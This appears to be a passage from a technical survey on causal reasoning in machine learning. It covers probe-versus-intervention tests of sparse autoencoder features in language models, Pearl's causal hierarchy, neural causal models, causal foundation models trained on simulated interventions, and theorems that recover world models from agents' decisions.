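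| On one prompt that got past the defences, a particular change produces a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

Decoding isn't enough to show that a layer affects the output, because the two can share a common cause inside the network. Suppose an early layer detects alarming words and sends this information both to layer 12 and, by a separate route, to the layers that produce a refusal. Layer 12 will predict refusals very well, but overwriting it won't affect them. The detector corresponds to Z in the coin example.

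Replacing a layer's activations may be enough to produce a refusal, but this doesn't show that refusals need the layer, because another part of the network could also produce them. A researcher can test for necessity by removing the layer's contribution, though self-repair complicates that test because other parts of the network may compensate for the removal.

A change in the refusal rate also doesn't show what happened on any particular prompt. Suppose a patch raises the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 20% to 60%. It may have turned 40 answers into refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have turned 60 answers into refusals and all 20 original refusals into answers, which would matter a lot for safety.

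Joshi and colleagues regard claims about single prompts as largely unverifiable without further supervision, because such claims require a structural causal model that determines what stays fixed. This seems too pessimistic for a network that runs deterministically, because an engineer can rerun the prompt with one exact replacement and observe the result. Their worry is much better founded for questions about concepts. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone decides which activations count as recognition, and several choices may fit the evidence.

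A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. This figure is rough because language models did most of the classifying and because the result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, the study treats "encodes" as a word that can make a counterfactual claim, but some researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can decode something.

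### Is it enough that a method works?

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic standard in December 2025. They would judge interpretability methods by their success on measurable proxy tasks, chosen so that success would bring progress towards a real goal. By this standard, a probe that catches harmful requests is good whether or not it has found a variable the model uses.

This approach avoids a known problem with how researchers often rate autoencoders. They measure how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder reconstructs activations, or how well a written description predicts when a feature is active. Joshi and colleagues agree that such scores can be a poor guide, and point out that descriptions can score well even on random structure.

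They object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. For example, if every harmful request in the test is rude, a probe that detects rudeness will pass. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that revert when someone rephrases the question, and probes on autoencoder features that fail when the data change.

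A pragmatist could reply that a broader test would catch these failures too. Adding polite harmful requests would expose the rudeness detector without any theory of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues concede that robustness testing solves part of the problem, and they have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. The two views therefore differ more on cases researchers can't test, such as attacks nobody has invented yet, than on those they can. In the untestable cases, engineers can at least use a stated assumption to identify what might go wrong.

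### Choosing features by their activations

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of whether this distinction matters in practice. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, each with its own direction in activation space. Researchers commonly look for the features behind a behaviour by observing which features' activations rise and fall with it. They then intervene by steering the model along a feature's direction or ablating the feature.

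Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether the scores used to choose features predict the effects of intervening on them. In one example, the language model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

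### Two functions that agree on all the data

A two-input example shows why such scores can fail. Suppose the data always satisfy x2 = 2·x1, and consider two networks:

```
f(x1, x2) = x2
g(x1, x2) = x2 + (x2 − 2·x1)
```

The bracket in g is zero on all the data, so f and g give the same outputs there. Any correlation, probe coefficient or other score computed from those inputs and outputs is therefore the same for both. If we set x1 = 3 and keep x2 = 2, f outputs 2 and g outputs 2 + (2 − 6) = −2.

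We could also multiply the bracket by any number t, and the new function would still fit all the data. The output would then be 2 − 4t, which can take any value, so the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. The observed span is the set of all directions that can be built from differences between activations in the data. In the example, it is a line along which x2 rises by 2 whenever x1 rises by 1. Changing x1 alone moves off that line. If the average edit lies outside the observed span, one can add a term to the network's function that is zero on all the data but changes the edit's effect by any chosen amount.

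The proof assumes that nothing else we know about the function excludes such terms. If we knew that the output depended only on x2, for example, we could rule out g.

Guo and colleagues found that, in real language models, typically more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed span. They compared prompts within groups that shared the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so each could span at most ten directions, while the activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every position in the text. Larger groups would have wider spans, so the 99.9% figure depends on the study's design and isn't a fixed property of the models.

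Anyone who has a network's weights can see what it does outside the span by running g with x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, or by computing its gradient.

### Is sensitivity outside the data an error?

The gradient of g with respect to x1 is −2, while the gradient of f is 0. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a general form of this example as evidence against gradients. The paper requires any two models that agree on the data to receive the same explanation, so it counts a nonzero score for x1 in g as an error. All four gradient methods it tests give x1 a nonzero score.

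This verdict is correct if the explanation is meant to be a dependency graph of the network's observed behaviour. Once we know x2, learning x1 tells us nothing more about the output, so x1 should have no edge. (By the same rule x2 should have no edge either, because x1 determines x2. The paper draws one anyway. A dependency graph says very little when the inputs determine each other.)

If the question is what happens when someone sets the network's input, the verdict is wrong and x1 should not get a score of zero. Raising x1 from 1 to 3 while x2 stays at 2 changes the output of g from 2 to −2, exactly as the gradient predicts (−2 × 2 = −4).

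The paper's own proposal for testing explanations on real data would also reject that zero. It suggests that if an explanation leaves out an edge, changing the corresponding input while holding the others fixed should not change the forecast, but g's forecast does change.

Asking what happens when someone changes x1 in the world is different again, because x2 may then change too:

| Question | Output of f | Output of g |
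|---|---|---|
| What is the output on the data point x1 = 1, x2 = 2? | 2 | 2 |
| What if someone sets the network's first input to 3 and leaves the second at 2? | 2 | −2 |
| What if x1 rises to 3 in the world and x2 follows to 6? | 6 | 6 |

A broken sensor or an attacker can produce an input like the one in the middle row, even though it may look artificial. Steering a language model changes its activations in much the same way.

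### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

To compare scores with interventions, Guo and colleagues need both on the same scale. Their estimand is

α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

Here H is the network's activations, F(H) is its output, Δ(H) is the edit, and ∇F(H) is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. E averages over prompts, so α is a gradient-based estimate of the edit's average effect.

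For the other side of the comparison, they fit a straight line that predicts the output from a summary of the activations, such as how strongly they point along a feature's direction. Multiplying the slope by the average edit gives the probe's prediction, ρ. They prove that

ρ − α = S + C − E′

where each term is a different source of disagreement. (E′ is a covariance, not the average E above.) They give a small example of each.

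The Stein residual, S, can be nonzero when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose the activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube. The line through the two data points has slope 1, but the gradient is 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, the slope gives ρ = 1 and the gradient gives α = 3, so S = 1 − 3 = −2.

C, the omitted-variable term, appears when the probe's slope includes the effect of something that the edit doesn't change. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output is the second one. A probe on the first activation has slope ρ = 1, but editing only the first has no effect (α = 0), so C = 1.

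E′, the edit-gradient covariance, is nonzero when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity vary together. Ablation removes more from a feature when it is more active, and the network may also be more sensitive then. Suppose the activation is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is a quarter of its square. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the slope between the two data points is 1/2. Ablation subtracts 1 on average, so ρ = −1/2. The gradient is 0 where the edit is 0, and 1 where the edit is −2, so α = −1 and E′ = −1/2.

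In this last example, the probe happens to be right. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 half the time, so the true average effect is −1/2. The gradient gives twice that because it doesn't reflect how the network's sensitivity falls as the activation shrinks. The theorem explains why a probe and a gradient disagree, but only an experiment can show which is closer to the true effect.

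### Testing the predictions by intervening

Guo and colleagues ran such experiments on four language models, each paired with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and a separate 1,755 to measure effects. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

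With very small steering steps, the gradients matched the measured effects almost perfectly, as gradients should, so this result mostly confirms that the calculations were right. The probes did badly even with these small steps. For features chosen because their probe coefficients were large, the typical coefficient was about 130 to 400 times the measured effect, depending on the model.

Ablation is a harder test for gradients because it removes the whole feature at once. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output, counting only ablations that had an effect. The last column compares the two predictions for steering with features from the discovery method.

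| Model | Correct sign from gradients | Correct sign from probes | Median size of the gradient estimate, as a share of the probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 3.2% |

The probes' score of 17% correct is worse than a coin flip partly because of the scoring. Each probe used only the activations at the last position of the prompt. If a feature was active only earlier in the prompt, the probe predicted that removing it would have no effect, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign. Some of the 83% counted as wrong were therefore predictions of no effect, not predictions in the wrong direction.

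Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided missing earlier positions, but they still overstated the effects overall. The finding that probes overstate effects therefore looks more robust than the exact sign figures.

The gradients had the right sign for nearly all features even when the steering step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half for most features. Someone who plans to steer a model strongly should measure the effect at the intended strength.

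The choice of score also affected which features a researcher would pick. In 28 comparisons, Guo and colleagues checked whether each score's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest measured response to steering. It was in 16 comparisons for the gradient estimate, three for the discovery method's own score and one for the probe coefficient.

They then removed sets of up to ten features together on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient on every model and task. The gradient sets had larger average effects than sets chosen by the discovery method on three models, but smaller ones on Gemma-2-2B. They designed this comparison after seeing their main results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the single-feature ablations, which they had planned in advance.

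Guo and colleagues still recommend activation scores for finding candidate features. A large measured effect does not prove that a feature is necessary for a behaviour or that it is the only mechanism behind it.

### Do measured effects carry over to other autoencoders?

A measured effect may also depend on which autoencoder supplied the feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. These are about the simplest features there are, and it is clear what removing one should do. Removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder that the researchers tested.

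However, the lasting damage depended on the family of autoencoders. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time, so the model could apparently do without those features. Features from two other families were much harder to replace. Cho and colleagues report that such differences appear even on the same base model, and they suspect that the way the autoencoders were trained causes them.

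"The model needs this feature to produce this word" is therefore a claim about a model and an autoencoder together. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the autoencoder helps define the intervention. A later section covers whether tests of some interventions can ever certify the results of others.

### When seeing and doing coincide

For one variable, observation alone answers the question about intervention. In the coin example, seeing X = 1 differs from setting X = 1 because Z influences both X and Y. Nothing inside a language model influences the prompt it receives. The model's outputs on a prompt therefore have the same distribution whether we happen to observe that prompt or choose it ourselves:

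P(output | prompt = x) = P(output | do(prompt = x))

*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) uses this fact to skip the level of interventions. The prompt is a root variable, meaning it has no causes in the model's causal graph, so we can learn how a model would respond to a prompt by recording how it does respond.

This holds for whole prompts but not for their properties. Suppose a model refuses polite requests less often in chat logs. People with harmless requests may also tend to be more polite, so we can't learn the effect of politeness from the logs alone. To measure it, a researcher would have to rewrite the same requests more politely and run them. In a conversation, the user's second message isn't a root variable either, because it depends on the model's first reply. In that case, the equation applies to the full text the model receives.

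Counterfactual questions about prompts are also easy to answer if the model always gives the same output to the same prompt. We can find out what it would have output for another prompt by running that prompt. But most chatbots generate text partly at random, and researchers disagree about what these questions mean for such models.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt 60% of the time and to another 50% of the time. If it has just answered "yes" to the first, what is the probability that it would have answered "yes" to the second? Beckers would say 50%, because we can't learn anything about the replies to other prompts from one reply. Chatzi et al. (2025) and Ravfogel et al. (2025) instead reuse the random numbers that produced the original reply, which makes a similar reply to the new prompt more likely. In this case their method gives 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

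Both answers fit every frequency that anyone could record, as did the two mechanisms in the coin example. Beckers argues that the choice should depend on the purpose. Keeping the random numbers lets people compare several models with fewer samples. But it hinders the search for a small change to a prompt that would have changed the answer, because it makes such changes look rarer. It also requires control over how the model samples its words, which companies don't usually give to their users.

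## Can a trained model say what would happen if we acted on the world?

Records of a language model's responses to prompts are enough to predict how it would respond to a prompt we choose, but records are rarely enough to predict the effects of acting on the world. Doctors, for example, give stronger treatments to sicker patients. A model trained on their records learns what happened after the treatments doctors chose, which may differ from what would happen if we chose the treatments ourselves.

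### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, the observational distribution does not determine all the interventional ones. Some other causal model generates exactly the same data but implies a different answer to at least one question about an intervention. "Almost all" means that if we picked a causal model's probabilities at random, the chance of picking an exception would be zero.

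Suppose nobody records Z in the coin example. A model could then leave Z out, toss a fair coin for X, and set Y to 1 with probability 0.78 when X = 1 and 0.22 when X = 0. This model matches the joint distribution of X and Y exactly. But under do(X = 1), it gives a probability of 0.78 that Y = 1, when the true probability is 0.60. More observations of X and Y wouldn't expose the mistake.

The data do rule out some answers. In half of all cases X is 1 anyway, so setting it to 1 changes nothing. These cases contribute 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 to the probability that Y = 1. In the other half X was 0, and nobody saw what Y would have been otherwise, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. The answer therefore lies between 0.39 and 0.89. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, give the general formula:

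P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + P(x′)

Here x′ means that X took its other value. By the same reasoning, the probability that Y = 1 under do(X = 0) is between 0.11 and 0.61, so the effect of X on Y could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.78. Without Z, the data don't show whether X raises or lowers the chance that Y = 1.

### Would a more powerful network help?

Neural networks can approximate almost any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a large enough network would therefore learn the causal model behind its data. It uses neural causal models, which are structural causal models in which every function is a neural network and the noise consists of random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables can share a random number to represent a hidden common cause.

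Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model with discrete variables, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still applies, so training on X and Y doesn't guarantee the right answer about an intervention, even though the network can represent it. One setting of the weights gives 0.60 for do(X = 1) and another gives 0.78, and both fit the data equally well.

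A correct causal graph can justify trusting a trained model's answer about an intervention. The graph has to show which variables directly cause which, and which pairs share a hidden cause. Xia and colleagues build it into the network by giving each function only the direct causes of its variable, and by sharing noise only where the graph shows a hidden common cause. They prove that all such networks that fit the data agree on an effect exactly when the graph and the data identify it. When the effect of X is identified, a researcher can replace the function for X with a constant, run the fitted network, and get the right answer, even if the network's other functions differ from those in the world.

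Xia and colleagues' algorithm also checks whether an effect is identifiable. It trains two networks with the same graph. Both must fit the data, but one makes the answer to the causal question as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. If we have only X and Y and the graph allows a hidden common cause, perfect training would give answers of 0.89 and 0.39. If we also have Z and the correct graph, both answers would be 0.60. Real training is imperfect, so the algorithm treats the answers as equal, and the effect as identifiable, if they differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.03. Simulations on eight small graphs, four of which make the effect identifiable, supported the approach.

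However, the algorithm assumes the graph is correct. If someone supplies a graph with an arrow from X to Y and no hidden cause, both networks will give 0.78, and the algorithm will report that the effect is identifiable.

Researchers have tried to get the missing information from assumptions about the world, simulated interventions, and the behaviour of agents under many different interventions.

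### Adjusting for a common cause

If the data include Z, an ordinary forecaster is enough to get the right answer. We train it on X and Z, set the X input to 1 in every row while leaving Z unchanged, and average the forecasts. With X = 1, the forecast is 0.3 when Z = 0 and 0.9 when Z = 1. Half the rows have each value of Z, so the average is 0.60. The same steps with X = 0 give 0.40.

This procedure is called adjustment. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, list the assumptions it usually relies on:

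- **Ignorability.** Among cases with the same recorded background (here, the same Z), those that got X = 1 would not have turned out differently from the rest under the same treatment.
- **Positivity.** Every value of X occurs with every value of Z. If X = 1 never occurred with Z = 0, the forecaster would have to guess the 0.3.
- **Stable treatments.** One case's outcome doesn't depend on another's treatment, and the treatment is the same thing for everyone. Vaccination breaks the first part, because my vaccination also protects you.

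Researchers can check positivity in the data, at least roughly. Ignorability fails when there is a hidden common cause, and Stith and colleagues describe it as untestable in practice.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can also produce an error. In the version of the coin example where X causes Z, adjusting for Z removes the part of the effect that passes through Z, so the estimate is 0.20 instead of 0.56.

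Even a correct graph doesn't determine the size of an effect. Suppose we know that X influences Y and that an unrecorded coin flip Z influences both. As before, X is 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2, depending on Z. The table gives three possible rules for Y.

| Probability that Y = 1 | Observed when X = 1 | Observed when X = 0 | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 + 0.38X + 0.30Z | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
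| 0.10 + 0.20X + 0.60Z | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 − 0.01X + 0.95Z | 0.78 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

All three worlds have the same graph and produce the same data on X and Y. Wang and colleagues' method of extracting a graph from a forecaster could recover the arrow from X to Y in each of them. But if X is exercise and Y is good health a year later, exercise improves health a lot in the first world and harms it slightly in the third.

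### Training on simulated interventions

In a simulator, anyone can carry out any intervention. Causal foundation models use this to learn about interventions without experiments on the real world. Their training repeats four steps:

1. The simulator draws a random structural causal model.
2. It generates a table of observations from that model.
3. It intervenes on the same model and records the result.
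4. The network receives only the table and has to predict the result of the intervention.

Once trained, the network takes a real table and estimates an effect in a single pass. TabPFN also learned from simulated tables, but it was trained to predict ordinary outcomes.

A perfectly trained network's answer is an average over the simulator's causal models, weighted by how well each model fits the table and how often the simulator produces it. As the table grows, models that fit badly lose their weight, and the simulator determines the proportions of those that fit equally well. Bellot and Dhir prove a version of this for their own network, whose predictions converge to the simulator's distribution restricted to models that generate the observed data.

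A network that receives only X and Y can't distinguish between the three worlds in the table above, so it must give the same answer for all three. If that answer is a single number, it is wrong in at least two of the worlds, and the choice of simulator determines which ones.

*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing models differ mainly in the causal structures their simulators allow. In CausalPFN's simulator, treatment depends only on recorded variables, so ignorability always holds. Given only X and Y from the coin example, an ideal version of this network would output 0.78, with less uncertainty as the data grew. The simulator in *Do-PFN* (2025) also produces hidden causes, so its network can output more uncertainty when there might be one. CausalFM has a separate network for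 each of several standard sets of assumptions, and the user has to choose the right network.

*Use What You Know* lets the user add causal knowledge by specifying, for any pair of variables, that the first causes the second, that it doesn't, or that this is unknown. In one example, a treatment T raises Y by 0.25 per unit and the noise is normally distributed, so the data alone can't determine which variable is the cause. Without further information, the network gave equal weight to "T causes Y" and "Y causes T". When the direction was supplied, its prediction matched the true effect. The direction is often known from which variable came first.

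Data can sometimes favour one causal direction even without such help. *Use What You Know* explains that if the simulator chooses each cause and each mechanism independently, some graphs become more probable than others that could have produced the same data. But this evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that real mechanisms are also independent.

Questions about individuals depend even more on the simulator. A patient's individual effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without treatment, and nobody observes both. Most causal foundation models treat the two outcomes as independent. Danisman and colleagues instead train on both outcomes of each simulated individual, so that the network can learn how they are related. If each outcome has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, individual effects have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, whereas assuming independence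 gives 2. But even a randomised trial on real patients can't identify that correlation, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the simulator's assumptions about it.

### How well do these models handle hidden causes?

Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, trained a network called TabPFN-CFM on simulated data in which some variables were hidden. It predicts the results of interventions and estimates which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. They tested it on 500 new simulated datasets that used a kind of mathematical function absent from its training data.

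TabPFN-CFM scored an AUROC of 0.83 at finding hidden causes, where guessing gives 0.5. FCI, a standard algorithm that allows for hidden causes, scored 0.56. TabPFN-CFM predicted the results of interventions with a mean squared error of 0.77, compared with 0.97 for Do-PFN and 0.89 for the best standard method. Supplying the true graph reduced its error to 0.74. These are good results, although the test graphs apparently came from the same generator as the training graphs. They show that the network can recognise the kinds of hidden causes its simulator produces, which may not be the kinds that occur in a hospital.

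Zhu and colleagues also give an example where the exact answer is known. A hidden variable U influences both a treatment and its outcome, and the network's predictions were close to the exact ones even without U. This is a weak test of hidden causes because, according to the equations in the paper, ignoring U and simply comparing treated with untreated cases would have overstated the effect by only about 3%.

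In a more complex example with a hidden variable, the network again predicted the result of the intervention well. But it also assigned a 94% probability to a direct arrow from the treatment to a variable that the treatment doesn't influence at all. Predicting the result of one intervention well therefore doesn't guarantee that the graph is right.

The researchers then used two real datasets with widely accepted causal graphs. The reference answers came from causal models based on those graphs, not from experiments. The table shows mean squared errors on one of the datasets, which covers Amazon sales. The S-learner is an ordinary predictor that has the treatment among its inputs, so using it for interventions only requires changing that input. The T-learner uses separate predictors for treated and untreated cases.

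| Method | Error on ordinary predictions | Error on interventions |
|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.002 | 7.269 |
| T-learner | 0.001 | 0.964 |
| Do-PFN | 0.006 | 0.593 |
| TabPFN-CFM | 0.013 | 0.455 |

Of these four methods, TabPFN-CFM was the least accurate at ordinary prediction but the most accurate about interventions. The S-learner's ordinary predictions were almost perfect, but it was very wrong about what would happen if someone changed the treatment. The methods differed much less on the other dataset, about law school admissions, where the S-learner's error on interventions was 0.931 and TabPFN-CFM's was 0.904. A model that predicts well can therefore be badly wrong about interventions, but how wrong depends on the data.

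Causal foundation models can also fail when there are no hidden causes. Stith and colleagues compared three of them on an existing benchmark that simulates outcomes based on a well-known study of job training. Ignorability holds by construction in this benchmark, which suits CausalPFN, whose estimates of the average effect were off by 17% and 24% on two groups of people. Do-PFN's were off by 88% and 89%, and CausalFM's by 94% and 95%, because both models shrank the effect almost to zero. The breadth of Do-PFN's simulator can't fully explain this, because CausalFM did the same in the version that assumes no hidden causes. Stith and colleagues also report that other researchers have found bias in some existing models, and tentatively attribute it to simulators that produce too little confounding.

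Bellot and Dhir more cautiously have the network give a range of possible answers. This requires a simulator that covers every causal model that could have produced the data. For two yes-or-no variables, where X may influence Y and both may share a hidden cause, eight kinds of case are enough. X is either 0 or 1, and Y follows one of four patterns: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Every causal model of this form is equivalent to some mixture of these eight cases, so the simulator can cover them all by drawing random mixtures.

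In the experiments, the ranges almost always contained the right answer. Their average width fell only from 0.70 with 10 rows of data to 0.63 with 400, because most of the remaining uncertainty was about causes rather than sampling. A range that wide may be too vague for choosing a treatment, but the user can at least see from it that the data don't settle the matter. The experiments covered only two binary variables, and the theory requires variables with finitely many values.

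### Recovering a causal model from an agent's decisions

Suppose a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a drug. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor has to know how the drug affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem that extends this idea to any agent, human or artificial.

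The theorem is about local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it, or flipping a yes to a no. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities, and the agent knows which mixture is in force. Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all decision tasks, an agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the causes of its utility, the score it tries to maximise. This includes causes that the agent never observes.

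They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility by changing the environment, as a doctor's treatment would if it changed the disease, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

In the coin example, we can work out a probability from an agent's decisions. The agent guesses the value of Y, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It sees none of the variables, but we tell it the rule. With probability q we set Y to 0, and otherwise we set X to 1 and let Y follow. The chance that Y = 1 is then (1 − q) × 0.60. An optimal agent guesses 1 while this is above 0.5, so as q rises it switches to guessing 0 at q = 1/6. If we see it switch there, we can calculate the chance that Y = 1 when we set X to 1, which is 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.60.

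An agent that confused seeing with doing would use 0.78 instead, and would not switch until q reached about 0.36. It would guess wrong for any q between the correct switching point and that one. Richens and Everitt's proof uses such switching points to reconstruct the whole causal model.

"Almost all" again allows exceptions. In the paper's example, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and the agent's utility is its decision plus Y. Changing X therefore doesn't change the expected utility of any decision. The agent can behave optimally without knowing that X affects Y, so we can't learn anything about X from its decisions. An agent that also wanted to avoid large losses would need to know about this effect.

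Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected utility is within δ of the maximum. Such an agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal arrows. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. In the guessing game, suppose the agent's expected score may be up to 0.05 below the best possible. If the agent switches at q = 1/6, we can conclude only that the probability under do(X = 1) is between about 0.57 and 0.63.

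They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these interventions. Making such decisions therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent still can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify. An agent trained only on observations would need correct assumptions to become robust in this way.

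The theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because we must first know that the agent's decisions are good, and finding that out normally means carrying out the interventions. An agent that switches at 0.36 looks just as decisive as one that switches at 1/6, so we need trials with X set to 1 to find out which is right.

### Agents that pursue many goals

A later theorem varies the goal instead of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can see the complete state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of success on every goal of up to n steps must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

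They prove that the agent's choices then determine the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and 0.033 when it can handle 501. These probabilities can be recovered by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two goals that it can't pursue together. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and enough of these comparisons give an estimate of P.

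The result does not hold for myopic agents, which optimize only for what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices put no useful bound on any of these probabilities, because the agent can pick the best action without estimating how likely it is to work.

They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in a small environment that the agent can fully see.

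A model of this kind answers some questions about interventions, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions. But it contains less causal knowledge than the model in the 2024 theorem. Suppose an action changes both the temperature and the pressure in a tank. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination, but they almost never show whether the temperature changed the pressure or the other way round. The agent can reach its goals without knowing this. But if an engineer fitted a valve that held the pressure constant, the agent would need to know.

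### Do real systems meet the conditions?

Both theorems have demanding conditions. The 2024 theorem requires an agent to make good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect, but have not proved, that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, and that the theorem extends to agents whose actions change their environment. The 2025 theorem requires the agent to see its whole environment. An AI agent working in a company or on the internet sees only a small part of its surroundings, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what such an agent would have to learn about the rest.

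Language models are a complicated case because their training data aren't purely observational. A model trained on medical journals may have learned that a drug reduced deaths in a randomised trial. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the information comes from people who carried out the intervention. To predict the effect of an intervention that nobody has tried, the model still needs assumptions. Richens and Everitt note that large models do well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about how.

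In some small domains, we can check experiments on a network's internals against the world. Richens and Everitt discuss a GPT model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the edited position, even for positions outside its training distribution. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can check those predictions. With a drug or a tax, we are still trying to find out the rules, so editing a network's internals can't replace a trial.

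### A test for a particular model

To find out whether a model can predict the effects of acting on the world, we have to compare its predictions with the results of real interventions. The comparison is most informative when the observed association differs from the causal effect and the result can't have been in the model's training data. The researcher should record the model's prediction and stated uncertainty before intervening on randomly chosen cases.

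In the coin example, 100 cases with X set to 1 would usually be enough for the test. The share with Y = 1 would be about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.05, so a model that predicted 0.78 would almost certainly fail. If X and Y had no common cause, both kinds of model would give the same answer, so passing would show very little.

One successful test supports predictions about that intervention under similar conditions. To support broader claims, the researcher would have to intervene on several variables, separately and in combination, and change background conditions that aren't in the model's inputs. No finite set of trials covers all the interventions in Richens and Everitt's theorem, so someone planning a particular action should test interventions as close to it as possible.

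Causal foundation models allow a further check that needs no experiment. The researcher can keep the data fixed and change the causal assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them. Changing the assumptions normally means retraining the network with a different simulator, but with the model in *Use What You Know* the researcher can supply each plausible graph in turn and compare the answers.

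## How free may the mapping between network and causal model be?

Researchers can test a claim about a network's own computation without running a trial in the world, but they must first choose a mapping that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable in the proposed causal model. If the mapping is complicated enough, it can carry out the causal model's steps itself, and a perfect score on the test is then weak evidence about the network.

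### What a flexible map can do

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons, so researchers transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, before swapping parts of them. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a rotation as its alignment map.

Different kinds of map go with different assumptions about how networks store information:

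| Map | What it can do | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Group the neurons as they are | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Linear | Rotate the activations, or add them together in fixed proportions | Each variable lies along straight directions in activation space |
| Non-linear | Apply any invertible function | Networks may store variables in any form |

Most work on causal abstraction uses linear maps and so relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption in the middle row. One argument for it is that later layers can easily use information stored along a direction. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but they describe small recurrent networks that do. In these networks, which learned to repeat sequences of symbols, a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and its length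 encodes the symbol's position. The hypothesis may therefore be a reasonable assumption for language models, but it isn't true of all networks.

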